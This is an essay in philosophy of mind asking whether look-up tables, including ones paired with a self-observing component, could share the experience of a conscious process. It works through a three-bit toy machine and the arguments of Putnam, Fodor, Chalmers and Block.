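# Look-up Tables, Self-Observation and Sameness of Experience

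## The question and the five machines it compares

A look-up table is a stored list that pairs every possible input with an output, as a printed table of square roots pairs each number with its root. The user finds the right row and copies the entry without calculating anything. Philosophers of mind use such tables as a test case for theories of consciousness. For any system that receives a limited range of inputs over a limited time, one could in principle list what it would do after each possible sequence of inputs, then build a device that only searches the list and outputs the entry it finds. An outsider who saw only inputs and outputs could not tell the device from the original. The essay *GAZP vs. GLUT* applies this idea to a human brain, replacing it with a giant table that covers all sense inputs and motor outputs. The question is whether the resulting body behaves exactly like a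 human being without being conscious.

People not only respond to what happens to them but also notice, remember and talk about their own thoughts and reactions. Some theorists think this self-observation is what makes a process conscious. Suppose a table of stored answers replaces all of a conscious process except one small part, which observes what the system is doing and reports on it. Does the resulting system have the same experience as the original process? If someone then enlarges the table to include the observer's reports and removes the observer, does the larger table also have that experience? One argument for answering yes to both questions rests on multiple realisability, the claim that the same mental state can occur in systems built differently.

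### Experience, function and observation

In this debate, experience means what it is like, from the inside, to be in a state. Philosophers also call it phenomenal consciousness. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, introduces it by example: the sting when you pinch the back of your hand, a tune you hum silently, the feeling of being thirsty or dizzy. Much mental activity is not experienced. Early visual processing extracts an object's shape from the light on the retina without our feeling it, and your knowledge that pomegranates are red was presumably not part of your experience five minutes ago. Schwitzgebel concedes that researchers agree on no definition in terms of measurements, component concepts or causes and effects, but thinks that shared examples fix the subject well enough. The lack of a definition by causes and effects matters for what follows because, if experience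 were a causal role by definition, nobody would need to argue that whatever has the causal role has the experience.

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of what it does, whatever it is made of. In *What Is Functionalism?*, Block (2007) asks what all pains have in common that makes them pains. A physicalist answers with a physical property, a behaviourist with behaviour, and a functionalist with a causal role. For example, tissue damage tends to cause pain, and pain tends to produce a desire to be rid of it and action to get away from the cause. Functionalism differs from behaviourism because this role includes relations to other inner states. Block illustrates this with a Coke machine that follows rules of the form "if the machine is in state S and receives input I, it emits output O and goes into state S′". Part of what it is to be in state S1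 is that a nickel moves the machine into S2, so any full description of S1 has to mention S2.

We need a more exact definition to say when two systems are functionally alike. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) specifies a functional organisation by the number of components, the possible states of each component, and the dependencies. The dependencies are how each component's next state depends on the inputs and the current states of all components, and how the outputs depend on those states. The definition leaves open what the components are made of, so they could be neurons or silicon chips. Chalmers adds that the two systems must be in corresponding states when they are compared, because a sleeping twin might share your organisation without sharing your experiences.

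Finally, an observer is a part of a system that reads the system's states and produces reports or memories of them. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Gary Drescher, July 18, 2016* (2016) describes a worked-out version of this idea by Drescher, an artificial intelligence researcher. In his model, sensations and thoughts are unconscious when they occur. An internal memory system, the "Cartesian Camcorder", records some of them, and consciousness of an event consists in other parts of the system replaying the recording. In the same conversation Luke Muehlhauser, the analyst who interviewed Drescher, suggested a precursor of the machine at the centre of this debate. He said one could start with a system that only has fixed responses to situations and add some set of algorithms that would make those responses conscious. Drescher agreed and gave the example of sneezing, which seems hard-wired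 even though there is something it is like to sneeze.

### Two kinds of equivalence

Two systems are boundary equivalent when they give the same outputs for every possible sequence of inputs, including sequences that neither system actually receives. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Canonical Functionalism*, define b_s(w) as the output that a system in state s gives after a further input history w. Two states s and s′ have the same complete future behaviour when b_s(w) = b_s′(w) for every finite w, including the empty history. Their example is an elevator controller, which one firm might build from relays and another as software. If every sequence of button presses produces the same door and cabin movements in both, no user can distinguish them.

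Internal equivalence is more demanding. Two systems are internally equivalent when they also have matching internal parts that respond in matching ways when disturbed. If forcing a component of the original to a new value changes the original's later course, the other system must contain a component on which the same interference has the corresponding effect. Two systems can have boundary equivalence without internal equivalence. Block made this point about intelligence in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, arguing that two systems could be exactly alike in their actual and potential behaviour, including what they would have done under other stimuli, and still differ in the information processing behind it.

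### A machine with three bits

Brains are too large to check by hand, so it helps to have a machine small enough to write out in full. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, supply most of one. It has two internal bits, x and y, each of which is 0 or 1. At each tick of a clock it receives an input bit u, and its output o is simply the present value of x. The update rule is

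next x = y
next y = x XOR u

where XOR, "exclusive or", gives 1 if its two arguments differ and 0 if they are the same. Nobody supposes that this device has any experience, and Kanai and Ma set that question aside. Its use is in checking claims about structure: if someone says that two machines are equivalent, one can look.

Kanai and Ma's machine has no observer, and the question needs one. So let there be a third bit, m, which reads the other two:

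next m = 1 if x and y were equal, otherwise 0

The value of m is the machine's report about itself. It always describes the previous tick, so it is also a very small memory. The rules for x and y don't depend on m. In an example run, the machine starts with x = 0, y = 1 and m = 0, and receives the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1.

| Time | x (output) | y | m (report) | Input that arrives next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
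| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

At time 0 the bits x and y differ, so m is 0 at time 1. By then x has taken the old value of y, and y has become 0 XOR 1, which is 1. The two bits now agree, so the report is 1 at time 2. Over the whole run the outputs are 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 and the reports are 0, 0, 1, 1, 0.

If the first input had been 0 and the other three unchanged, the outputs would have been 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 and the reports 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. A device that only plays back a recording of the actual run, which Kanai and Ma call a trace player, would get this case wrong. It matches the machine only on the recorded history, so it is not even boundary equivalent.

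### Five ways to build it

The machine just described is the self-observing process. It computes its states step by step in three physical registers, and the register for m takes its value from the registers for x and y.

A bare table gives the same outputs without computing them. It has one row for every input history the machine could receive, and each row holds one output. For up to four inputs there is 1 empty history, 2 histories of length one, then 4, 8 and 16, which makes 31 rows. A table for up to T inputs has 2^(T+1) − 1 rows, so ten inputs take 2,047. The key to each row has to be the whole input history. In the run above, an input of 1 arrives three times and is followed by an output of 1 twice and 0 once, so a table with one row for "0" and one for "1" would fail. The key can omit the machine's own earlier outputs because the past inputs determine them, as McDermott (2013) notes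 for a table of conversations in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. The device that uses the table therefore needs a growing record of inputs and a way to find the matching row. It has no x, no y and no observer, and it gives no reports.

An observed table is a bare table joined to an observer that still runs. Building one poses a problem because the original observer reads x and y, and a bare table contains neither. In this machine, the outputs happen to be enough. Because next x = y, the next output always equals the present y, so x and y are equal exactly when the output is about to repeat. The new observer therefore keeps the previous output in a one-bit store, compares it with the current one, and reports 1 if they match. Starting from a report of 0, it turns the outputs 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 into the reports 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, exactly as before. In other systems,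 the outputs may not reveal the states the observer used to read.

An extended table needs no running observer. It has the same 31 rows as the bare table and a second column for the reports. Nine of its rows are enough to cover the actual run and the run that would have followed a first input of 0:

| Inputs so far | Output | Report |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
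| 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Whoever fills in the table has to work out the reports beforehand. After that, the search mechanism is the only part of the device that compares anything, and it compares the record of inputs with the keys.

The last machine uses a next-state table, which gives the next internal state from the present state and input. It keeps the three registers of the self-observing process but lacks the circuitry that calculates their new values. At each tick it finds the row for the current x, y and u and copies three bits into the registers.

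| x | y | u | Next x | Next y | Next m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Eight rows are enough however long the machine runs, since the registers carry forward whatever matters about the past. (The key omits the present value of m because no later value depends on it.) The table is a hardware version of Block's list of rules for the Coke machine. In *Re: Can Pure Lookup Tables Be Conscious?*, a message to an internet discussion list, Corbin (2001) described a similar but much larger table for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed local rule. One can calculate each new generation cell by cell, use the configuration of the whole board as an address and fetch the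 next generation from a vast table, or lay down a stored sequence of boards in order. Corbin regarded the last as lifeless playback, and thought the dispute depended on whether fetching by address was more like playback or more like calculation.

If the reports count as part of the output, the self-observing process, the observed table, the extended table and the next-state table are boundary equivalent for up to four inputs. The bare table matches them only on o. With a fifth input, the three machines that depend on 31 rows have no row to look up, so comparing them with a living system always requires a table long enough to cover the system's whole life, or whatever part of it is in question.

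### The argument in four steps

Suppose now that the self-observing process is something far richer than three bits, and that it is conscious. The argument then runs as follows.

1. Experience depends on functional organisation: systems with the same functional organisation have the same experience.
2. The self-observing process and the observed table are functionally equivalent.
3. The observed table and the extended table are functionally equivalent.
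4. Therefore the self-observing process, the observed table and the extended table all have one and the same experience.

This argument is a reconstruction from the work of writers with different purposes, and nobody appears to have published it whole. Step 1 is close to Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance, which says that, under the actual laws of nature, the same organisation always comes with the same experience. Multiple realisability makes this principle attractive, and Chalmers offers separate arguments for it. The principle is weaker than functionalism in Block's sense, which holds that mental states are functional states.

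McDermott gives the fullest defence of the move from process to table, arguing that a program can be turned into a table of stored replies through a series of mechanical rewritings, like those optimising software routinely performs, and that there is no plausible point along the way at which it would lose its mental states. That is nearly the whole argument, but it concerns belief and intelligence, and McDermott deliberately leaves out phenomenal consciousness. An exchange on an internet mailing list comes closer to experience. In *Re: Implementation*, Hal (1999) reports the roboticist Hans Moravec's view that a table of all possible conversations is as conscious as the program that generated it. Hal was not convinced, because a program may have private thoughts that no conversation would ever bring out. A week later, in *RE: Implementation*, Hal (1999) tentatively put the inference more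 sympathetically, writing that if a table with the same input-output behaviour counts as carrying out the same computation as a conscious program, perhaps it too should count as conscious. None of these writers gives the table a separate observer, an idea that comes from the conversation between Drescher and Muehlhauser.

Kanai and Ma's *Canonical Functionalism* comes closest to a formal statement. It defines a position on which two states with identical complete future behaviour share every property relevant to consciousness, and a large enough table can qualify. Kanai and Ma do not endorse the conclusion that such tables are conscious. They say that a committed functionalist of this kind must accept it unless they can name a further property that the table lacks.

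The four-step argument is valid if "functional" means the same thing throughout. Equivalence is transitive, so steps 2 and 3 make the process and the extended table functionally equivalent, and the conclusion follows by step 1. But "functional equivalence" could mean either boundary equivalence or internal equivalence. If it means boundary equivalence, steps 2 and 3 are true of the toy machines by construction, and a reader can check all 31 rows in half an hour. Step 1 must then claim that experience depends only on the complete pattern of inputs and outputs. This is a much stronger claim than Chalmers's principle, which concerns components and the dependencies among them. If it means internal equivalence, step 1 is much closer to what Chalmers defends, but someone then has to find parts in a list of input histories that correspond to x and y and behave like them when disturbed.

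The bare table and the next-state table are controls and appear in none of the four steps. Comparing the bare table with the observed table isolates what the observer contributes. The next-state table makes it possible to distinguish using stored answers from having no internal parts, two features that are easily confused.

### Some experience, or the same experience

Step 4 claims both that the observed table and the extended table have some experience and that their experience is the same as that of the original process. Chalmers separates these claims by considering two traditional objections to functionalism, absent qualia and inverted qualia ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience). In a case of absent qualia, a system has the right organisation but no experience. In a case of inverted qualia, it has experience of a different kind. For example, it makes all the colour discriminations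 you make, but experiences red things the way you experience blue ones. Chalmers answers these objections with two thought experiments. In the first, experience gradually fades. Even if this argument succeeds, it shows only that a functional duplicate is conscious, and leaves open whether its experience is like yours. In the second, a switch makes experience "dance" back and forth between two kinds, which is meant to tell against both objections. Kanai and Ma's condition in *Canonical Functionalism* is meant to cover whether a system has experience, what kind of experience it has, and its level of consciousness.

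Adding an observer widens the gap between the two claims. On Drescher's model, to be conscious of an event is to replay a record of it. Someone who accepts that model might grant that an observed table has experience, because its observer still runs, but doubt that this is the original experience, because the observer now reads a sequence of stored outputs instead of the states of a working process. In the toy machine, the reports are 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 in both cases, but in the original they record that x and y agreed, while in the observed table they record that an output repeated.

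## Multiple realisability: why a mind might not depend on what it is made of

Step 1 of the argument is that systems with the same functional organisation have the same experience. Much of its appeal comes from the observation that animals with very different bodies seem to have the same mental states. If people and octopuses both feel pain, then pain can hardly be a particular arrangement of human nerve tissue. But two systems can differ in what they are made of or in how they work, and a look-up table may differ from a brain in both ways.

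### Pain in an octopus

The point about octopuses comes from Putnam's 1967 paper *The Nature of Mental States*. Putnam considered the theory that pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain, and treated it as an empirical hypothesis, like the hypothesis that temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy. Its defenders would have to find a state that occurs in the brain of every creature in pain, including mammals, reptiles, molluscs and any extraterrestrials, and that could not occur in a creature incapable of pain. Putnam conceded that such a state might exist, since octopuses and mammals evolved almost identical eyes from different kinds of cells. But brain-state theorists make the same claim about every mental state, so they would be wrong if even one, such as hunger, went with different physical-chemical states in mammals and octopuses. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that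 we could find a case like this.

Putnam proposed instead that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. He modelled the organism with a table of rules like the one for Block's Coke machine, except that the rules give probabilities for the organism's next state and movement. Roughly, a creature is in pain when it receives signals from organs that detect damage and assigns a strongly negative value to the condition they signal. The table leaves out chemistry, and Putnam noted that even a body with an immaterial soul could satisfy it.

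This is a conjecture about what biologists will find, and it is too weak to establish step 4, because a person and an octopus can both be in pain without their pains feeling exactly alike.

Putnam also rejected the idea that pain is a disposition to behave in certain ways, for a reason that matters for look-up tables. Suppose a surgeon cuts all the motor nerves of two animals, and cuts the pain fibres of only one. Neither animal can move, so they are alike in actual and potential behaviour, but only the one with intact pain fibres can feel pain. If outputs are bodily movements, the animals are boundary equivalent even though their experiences differ. A defender of boundary equivalence could count signals inside the brain as outputs, but that means specifying some of the internal structure.

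### From pain to money

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended Putnam's point to sciences other than physics. Reducing economics to physics in the strict sense requires laws that pair each economic kind with a physical kind. Fodor's example is Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. The monetary exchanges it covers can involve strings of wampum, dollar bills or a signature on a cheque. A physical description of them all would be an enormous list of alternatives joined by "or", and to support a law it would have to include every possible system of money. Physicists have no use for such a category. Each exchange is still a physical event, but what makes them all monetary exchanges is not a shared physical property. Fodor thought that psychology probably relates to neurology as economics does to physics, and that computers would make this plainer, since machines built out of practically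 anything might fall under psychological laws.

On Fodor's view, things made of different materials can belong to the same psychological kind, but only if they fall under the same psychological laws, including laws about what would have happened in other circumstances. A table of stored outputs can satisfy any law that links stimuli to behaviour. It is much less clear that it satisfies laws that link one thought to another, because it may contain nothing that corresponds to the thoughts. In *What Psychological States are Not*, Block and Fodor (1972) had already criticised behaviourists on similar grounds, for ignoring the laws that govern how mental states affect one another.

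### Trouble with machine states

Block and Fodor argued for multiple realisability partly from medical evidence that early brain damage can lead right-handed people to develop language in the right hemisphere instead of the left. They added that distantly related species may evolve a similar psychology under similar pressures, just as they evolve similar shapes. They also thought that one could probably build a machine that resembled an organism psychologically but not physiologically.

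Block and Fodor also attacked the simplest functionalist theory, which identifies each type of mental state with one state in a machine table. Such a machine is in exactly one state at a time, but a person can feel one thing while thinking another, and both can affect what the person does. A better model would be several communicating automata running in parallel. An algorithm can convert any such group into a single equivalent automaton, but they denied that both could be the best description of the same organism.

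The theory also draws distinctions in the wrong places. If one person is most likely to say "damn" after stubbing a toe and another to say "darn", the theory implies that their pains are of different types. Because a machine table is a list, it can't represent the fact that believing P is somehow part of believing P and Q. Limits of memory aside, a person could have infinitely many different beliefs, which no finite list can hold. Block and Fodor compared mental states to sentences, which people build from a stock of words by following rules.

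A functionalist could try to repair these faults by looking for a better description of the organisation. Block and Fodor were more worried about experience. Perhaps a state has to feel like pain to be pain, however it is connected to everything else. For all anyone knew, a state could have the right connections without any feeling, a possibility known as absent qualia. The theory would then describe a creature as being in pain while it felt nothing, which they called "totally unacceptable". They saw that this problem might defeat every kind of functionalism, and set it aside. The classic case for multiple realisability is therefore strongest for beliefs, memories and hunger, and much weaker for experience, the subject of step 1.

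Philosophers have since questioned the empirical evidence too. Bechtel and Mundale, in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999), objected that Putnam's comparison uses a coarse standard for mental states and a fine one for brain states. It treats human and octopus hunger as the same state even though people and octopuses look for food and eat it very differently, yet it treats modest anatomical differences as enough to make their brain states different. Neuroscientists, by contrast, routinely identify the same brain area in different species. Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), argued that a difference in composition counts as multiple realisation only when the two systems do the same job in relevantly different ways, and that good examples are rarer than philosophers assumed.

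A functionalist can correctly reply that step 1 is a conditional claim about systems that share an organisation, so it could be true even if only brains had our organisation. But anyone who gives this reply gives up the octopus as evidence. If similar minds usually go with similar mechanisms, the variety of animals gives us little reason to think that the mechanism doesn't matter.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

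Chalmers's gradual-replacement argument is directly about experience and doesn't depend on octopuses. He supposes, in order to refute it, that a silicon system called Robot has exactly your organisation but no experience. He then imagines a series of systems between you and Robot, each made by replacing a few more of your neurons with chips.

Each chip has to do everything the neuron did for the rest of the system. It needs a state for each of the neuron's relevant states and the same effects on the same neighbours. It must also respond to every possible combination of incoming signals, including those that never arrive, as the neuron would have. The first chips need transducers, which convert electrical and chemical signals into digital ones and back. Once chips have replaced two neighbouring neurons, an ordinary digital connection can link the chips. Timing matters too, and Chalmers admits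 that one cannot simply swap in a circuit that runs much faster or slower.

The unit for y in the three-bit machine receives x and u and must supply x XOR u to the units for x and m. A relay could do this, and so could a four-entry list of the answers. A recording of the values y took in the example run would not work, because if the first input had been 0, y should have gone to 0 at once, which the recording would not do.

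If Robot has no experience, then yours must either vanish suddenly or fade somewhere along the series. If it vanished suddenly, swapping a single neuron could extinguish all your experience, and Chalmers knows of no such jump in the basic laws of nature. If it faded, a system halfway along the series, called Joe, would be wrong about nearly everything he experiences. At a basketball game, Joe talks about the bright red and yellow uniforms but experiences only tepid pink and murky brown. He complains of a throbbing headache but feels only the mildest twinge. Some people with brain damage sincerely deny that they are blind, but their judgement is impaired, whereas Joe reasons as well as you do. Chalmers finds Joe's case so implausible that he concludes experience would not fade, and that Robot is therefore conscious.

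The philosopher John Searle described the middle of the series differently. In his version, you would be trying to cry out that you were going blind while your voice calmly reported a red object. Chalmers replies that no process in the system corresponds to your new belief that you are going blind, because the remaining neurons work as before and the chips do what the missing neurons would have done.

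Chalmers uses the switch to rule out inverted qualia. Suppose that Robot sees blue where you see red, and that the series between you is divided into ten steps, each replacing a tenth of the brain. Ten unnoticeable changes could not add up to the difference between red and blue, so at least one step must make a noticeable difference. Chalmers installs the silicon circuit from that step in the earlier system as a backup, with its inputs connected so that its state matches that of the neurons. Flipping the switch now changes the experience from red to blue, and flipping it back restores red. But the organisation is unaffected, so a person looking straight at an apple notices nothing as its colour changes back and forth. Chalmers thinks this is even harder to believe than Joe's case. He adds that the molecules in your brain are changing all the time, so if material alone could alter experience,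 the colours you see might be changing now without your noticing.

Chalmers presents this as an argument from plausibility and accepts that it doesn't rule out differences too slight to notice, changes outside the focus of attention, or effects of a system's speed or history. Critics have found larger gaps. Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, Bifurcation and Fading Qualia*, warn against assuming that an abrupt change needs an abrupt cause. Chalmers had already replied that even a sensitive physical system passes through intermediate values, so there would still be a case like Joe's, in which experience has faded. But if the change is continuous and very steep, replacing a whole neuron could take the system past the faded stage in one step. Chalmers could then replace the neuron part by part, but it would be harder to say what Joe would be wrong about, or for how long.

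Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, challenges Chalmers's argument about the switch. He argues that if the front of the brain receives exactly the same signals from the back as before, it is not absurd to suppose that introspection would miss a real change in experience. This seems right as far as it goes, because the design of the backup circuit guarantees that the person will report no change, whatever happens to the experience. Chalmers can still claim that a rational person who is paying attention notices large changes in experience. That claim is plausible for brains as we know them, but his argument is only as strong as our reasons for extending it to brains with a switch.

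### A nation acting as a brain

Some functionalist systems look so unlike a mind that people doubt step 1 as soon as they picture them. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block imagines a body like yours with a hollow head full of little men. A bank of lights shows the sensory inputs, a card on the wall shows the current state, and each man carries out one entry of the machine table that describes you. One man waits until the card reads G and light 17 comes on, then presses output button 191 and changes the card to M. Block next gives the job to the billion people of China, who use radios to run an artificial body for an hour and read the current state from satellites overhead. On Putnam's kind of functionalism, this system has your mental states. Block thinks there is at least an initial doubt that being this system is like anything.

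The system's short life doesn't disqualify it, because its organisation depends on what it would do during that hour if its state or input were different. Block argues that its slowness doesn't disqualify it either, since we might meet intelligent creatures with whom we could communicate only by time-lapse photography. Putnam's theory excluded creatures made of parts that could themselves feel pain, a restriction he added to rule out swarms of bees. Block replies with a story about tiny people who fly spaceships in imitation of elementary particles and so produce artificial oxygen and carbon. A colonist who lived on food made from this matter would eventually consist of it, and would presumably still feel pain.

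Chalmers answers that a mass of a hundred billion neurons is no more obviously suited to experience than a nation is. He also extends the replacement argument by swapping neurons for tiny people, one at a time. Anyone who denies experience to the resulting population then has to explain what happens to Joe's experience during the replacement. Block replies to the comparison with neurons that we know brains can have experience because we have both brains and experience. On his view, we have no such knowledge about nations, and the best explanation of the artificial body's winces is that someone designed it to wince as we do.

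But the two populations work differently, as we can see with the three-bit machine. In Block's version, each of the eight combinations of x, y and m has its own letter. With two possible inputs, the table has sixteen entries, so sixteen people watch one display, each waiting for one combination of letter and input, and nobody is responsible for x. In Chalmers's version, three people, one each for x, y and m, pass bits among themselves. Both versions produce the same outputs and reports. Replacing parts one at a time leads to Chalmers's three people, so even if the replacement argument succeeds, it gives us no reason to attribute experience to a system organised like Block's sixteen.

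### Living tissue

Other opponents of step 1 think that experience requires biology. Saad (2024), in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, distinguishes several versions of this view. The strictest identifies every experience with a biological state. A looser version holds that some biological state is always enough to produce the experience, whether or not the two are identical. On hybrid views, experience depends partly on biology and partly on something else. For instance, functional organisation might fix the structure of your colour experience while biology determines whether red things look red to you or blue. On tethering views, experience depends on functional organisation alone, but the laws of nature tie that organisation to living things. All of these views imply what Saad calls the biological requirement, the claim that under the actual laws of nature, having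 an experience requires having a biological state. Saad proposes examining this requirement to find out whether biology rules out conscious AI, but does not defend it.

Two recent papers defend more specific versions of these views. Seth, in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), connects experience with life processes such as metabolism, and doubts that what a brain does can be separated from what it is the way software can be separated from hardware. Block, in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025), argues that functionalists have neglected the possibility that experience requires both the brain's computations and the biological mechanisms that carry them out. Both sides have difficulty supporting their position because every creature we are confident is conscious has both the organisation and the biology.

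A hybrid view makes step 1 false, while a tethering view leaves it true but inapplicable to silicon, because silicon never has the right organisation. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle is consistent with laws that sharply limit which materials can have the organisation that consciousness requires, and Chalmers agrees. If no chip can do a neuron's job, there is no silicon duplicate to which the principle could apply. In practice, whether a chip can do the job depends on how much the job includes. If it includes reproducing a neuron's chemistry, growth and energy use as well as its firing, anything that could do it might have to be a neuron.

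Views that require a mind to be biological don't count against look-up tables in particular. Someone could store a table in living nerve cells, and the device would meet the requirement while still working by look-up.

### Same material, same algorithm, same outputs

A substitute can match the original in material, in algorithm, or only in input-output function. Here, two systems share an algorithm when they get from inputs to outputs through corresponding steps in corresponding parts. They share an input-output function when they are boundary equivalent. Systems that share an algorithm must also share an input-output function, but systems can share a function while using different algorithms. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) gives the example of a machine that outputs 0 whatever number it receives, and another that works out whether the number is prime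 and then outputs 0 either way.

| Argument | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam's octopus | Anatomy and chemistry | The rough pattern of inputs, states and behaviour |
| Fodor's money | Physical description | The laws that apply |
| Chalmers's chips | The material of each part | The parts, their possible states and how they depend on one another |
| Replacing a process with a table | The internal parts and steps | The output for every input history |

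The first three arguments, if they succeed, show that a mind could survive a change of material that kept its organisation, but not that it could survive a change that kept only its outputs. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers, 2012) lists changes that should leave a mind unaffected, such as moving or stretching the system, replacing small parts with others that do the same local job, or replacing a mechanical link with an electrical one. The list does not include turning the system into a look-up table, and Chalmers allows that a giant look-up table might behave correctly and have no mind at all.

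The extended table does, however, have the same organisation as the original in the weaker sense used in Putnam's theory, where each internal state is a single item with no parts. Chalmers shows that if a device gives the right outputs and keeps a record of its inputs, one can treat each record as standing for a state of the original. (The device may also need a dial for any states the inputs never lead to.) The extended table keeps such a record. In the three-bit machine, the empty record stands for x = 0, y = 1, m = 0. The record "1" stands for 1, 1, 0, and "1, 0" stands for 1, 1, 1. All eight states turn up within three inputs, so the table needs no dial. Whenever another bit arrives, the longer record stands for the correct next state, until the rows run out. By this standard, the extended table and the original process have the same machine table, and functionalism has nearly become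 behaviourism. Putnam himself later drew that conclusion and used it against functionalism.

Chalmers responds by requiring a state to have components that occupy separate regions of the physical system and can vary independently. The original machine meets this requirement because one can flip x without changing y or m. The extended table does not, because no part of its record holds x. To change only x, one would have to erase the record "1" or rewrite it as "0, 0".

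Even this standard is looser than sameness of algorithm. Brown, in *Combinatorial-State Automata and Models of Computation*, objects that Chalmers's formalism doesn't represent algorithms clearly and allows any computation to happen in a single step. For example, the three registers of the machine with the next-state table have the organisation Chalmers asks for, yet the machine looks up each new state where the original works it out. Anyone who thinks that experience depends on working out the state needs a stricter condition than Chalmers's. They also need a separate argument for that condition, because replacing neurons with chips doesn't provide one.

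## The bare look-up table: how it works, its size and where its answers come from

People often save work by memorising answers. In *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, Šekrst and Skansi (2021) give the example of a child who multiplies 771 by 81. She knows the products of single digits by heart, so she doesn't have to work out 7 × 8, but she still has to carry, shift and add to reach 62,451. If she had memorised the product of every pair of numbers up to three digits, she could recall the answer. Šekrst and Skansi say that a program made this way feels like cheating, because all the real computation went into its code beforehand.

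A bare table uses look-up for everything a system does. The best-known example is a conversation machine that Block described in 1981 to show that something could converse like a person without having any intelligence.

### A machine for an hour's conversation

Block's target was a theory of intelligence that grew out of the Turing test. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The best behaviourist version Block could construct defines intelligence as the capacity to give a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks. He chose the word "capacity" because a paralysed person, or someone who prefers to play dumb, can be intelligent without being disposed to show it. The usual counterexamples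 to behaviourism, such as an actor pretending to be in pain, do not refute this theory, because it is hard to see how anyone could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent. Block offered his machine as a counterexample that would have the capacity to reply sensibly without being intelligent.

The programmers start with every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour. The number of strings is finite because English has a finite number of words and typists have a top speed. The programmers pick out the strings that read as a conversation in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. The standard is generous, so nonsense counts as a sensible reply to a request for nonsense. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might imagine one character throughout. Block suggests his Aunt Bertha, whose nephew has asked her to answer silly questions on a teletype.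 The programmers record all the sensible strings on tape.

The machine that uses the tape is very simple. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The interrogator answers with C. The machine then finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up. Block also describes a smaller version, in which the programmers write one reply to each possible opening remark, then one reply to each possible response to that, and so on. The result is a branching tree, and the interrogator's remarks determine which branch the machine follows.

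Block argues that programmers could in principle do the same for a robot's whole behaviour. He imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras, sending the brain a series of grids of black and white dots. There are only finitely many such series of a given length, so programmers could list them all. Nobody would call the Martians unintelligent because their eyes work this way. The extension to all behaviour matters here because most experience doesn't involve typing.

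Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had already raised the idea as an objection to Turing in 1956, as Jack Copeland notes in his introduction to Turing's paper. They imagined a machine with an arbitrarily chosen response to every possible input, which it looked up in a "dictionary". They thought it would pass Turing's test without fitting our usual idea of thinking. They specified, in a parenthesis, that the input situation had to include the past history.

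Block's machine needs whole histories as keys, just as the table for the three-bit machine did. A commenter on *GAZP vs. GLUT* objects that a table has no memory. If you tell it that x = 4 and then ask what x is, it can't contain the answer, because someone wrote it before you chose the number. The next comment replies that the key can be both messages together. One row then pairs "x = 4. What is x?" with "4", another pairs "x = 5. What is x?" with "5", and there is a row for everything else you might have said. Keying on the whole history also lets the machine give an impatient reply when you ask the same question three times. The machine's memory is only a transcript of the conversation, and whatever a person would have concluded from that transcript is already in the rows.

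McDermott points out that the table has to cover timing too. Aunt Bertha would probably take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so each stored reply needs a list of times at which to type its characters. An interrogator could also type the same sentence twice, once slowly and once quickly, and ask which was which. The programmers would then have to put timings into the keys as well, which would greatly increase the number of rows. McDermott avoids this problem by assuming that each message reaches the machine all at once.

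### What follows about intelligence, and what doesn't follow about experience

Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence on display belongs to the programmers. The capacity to reply sensibly is therefore not enough for intelligence, which also depends on how a system produces its replies. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. He thinks only that at least one way of producing the right behaviour involves no intelligence, not that every intelligent creature has to process information as we do.

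This conclusion is about thought, and extending it to experience requires a further premise. One candidate is that experience requires thought, but many people believe that newborn babies, and animals that reason very little, can feel pain. Another is that experience, like intelligence, requires a certain richness of information processing. Block admits that he can't say what this richness is even for intelligence, beyond guessing that it involves general principles of learning and problem-solving, and experience might require something quite different. His point about the programmers doesn't supply the missing premise either. If the machine types "My knee hurts", it does so because a programmer thought that Aunt Bertha would say it. That means the sentence gives us no reason to think that the machine is in pain, but it doesn't give us a reason to deny that the machine is in pain.

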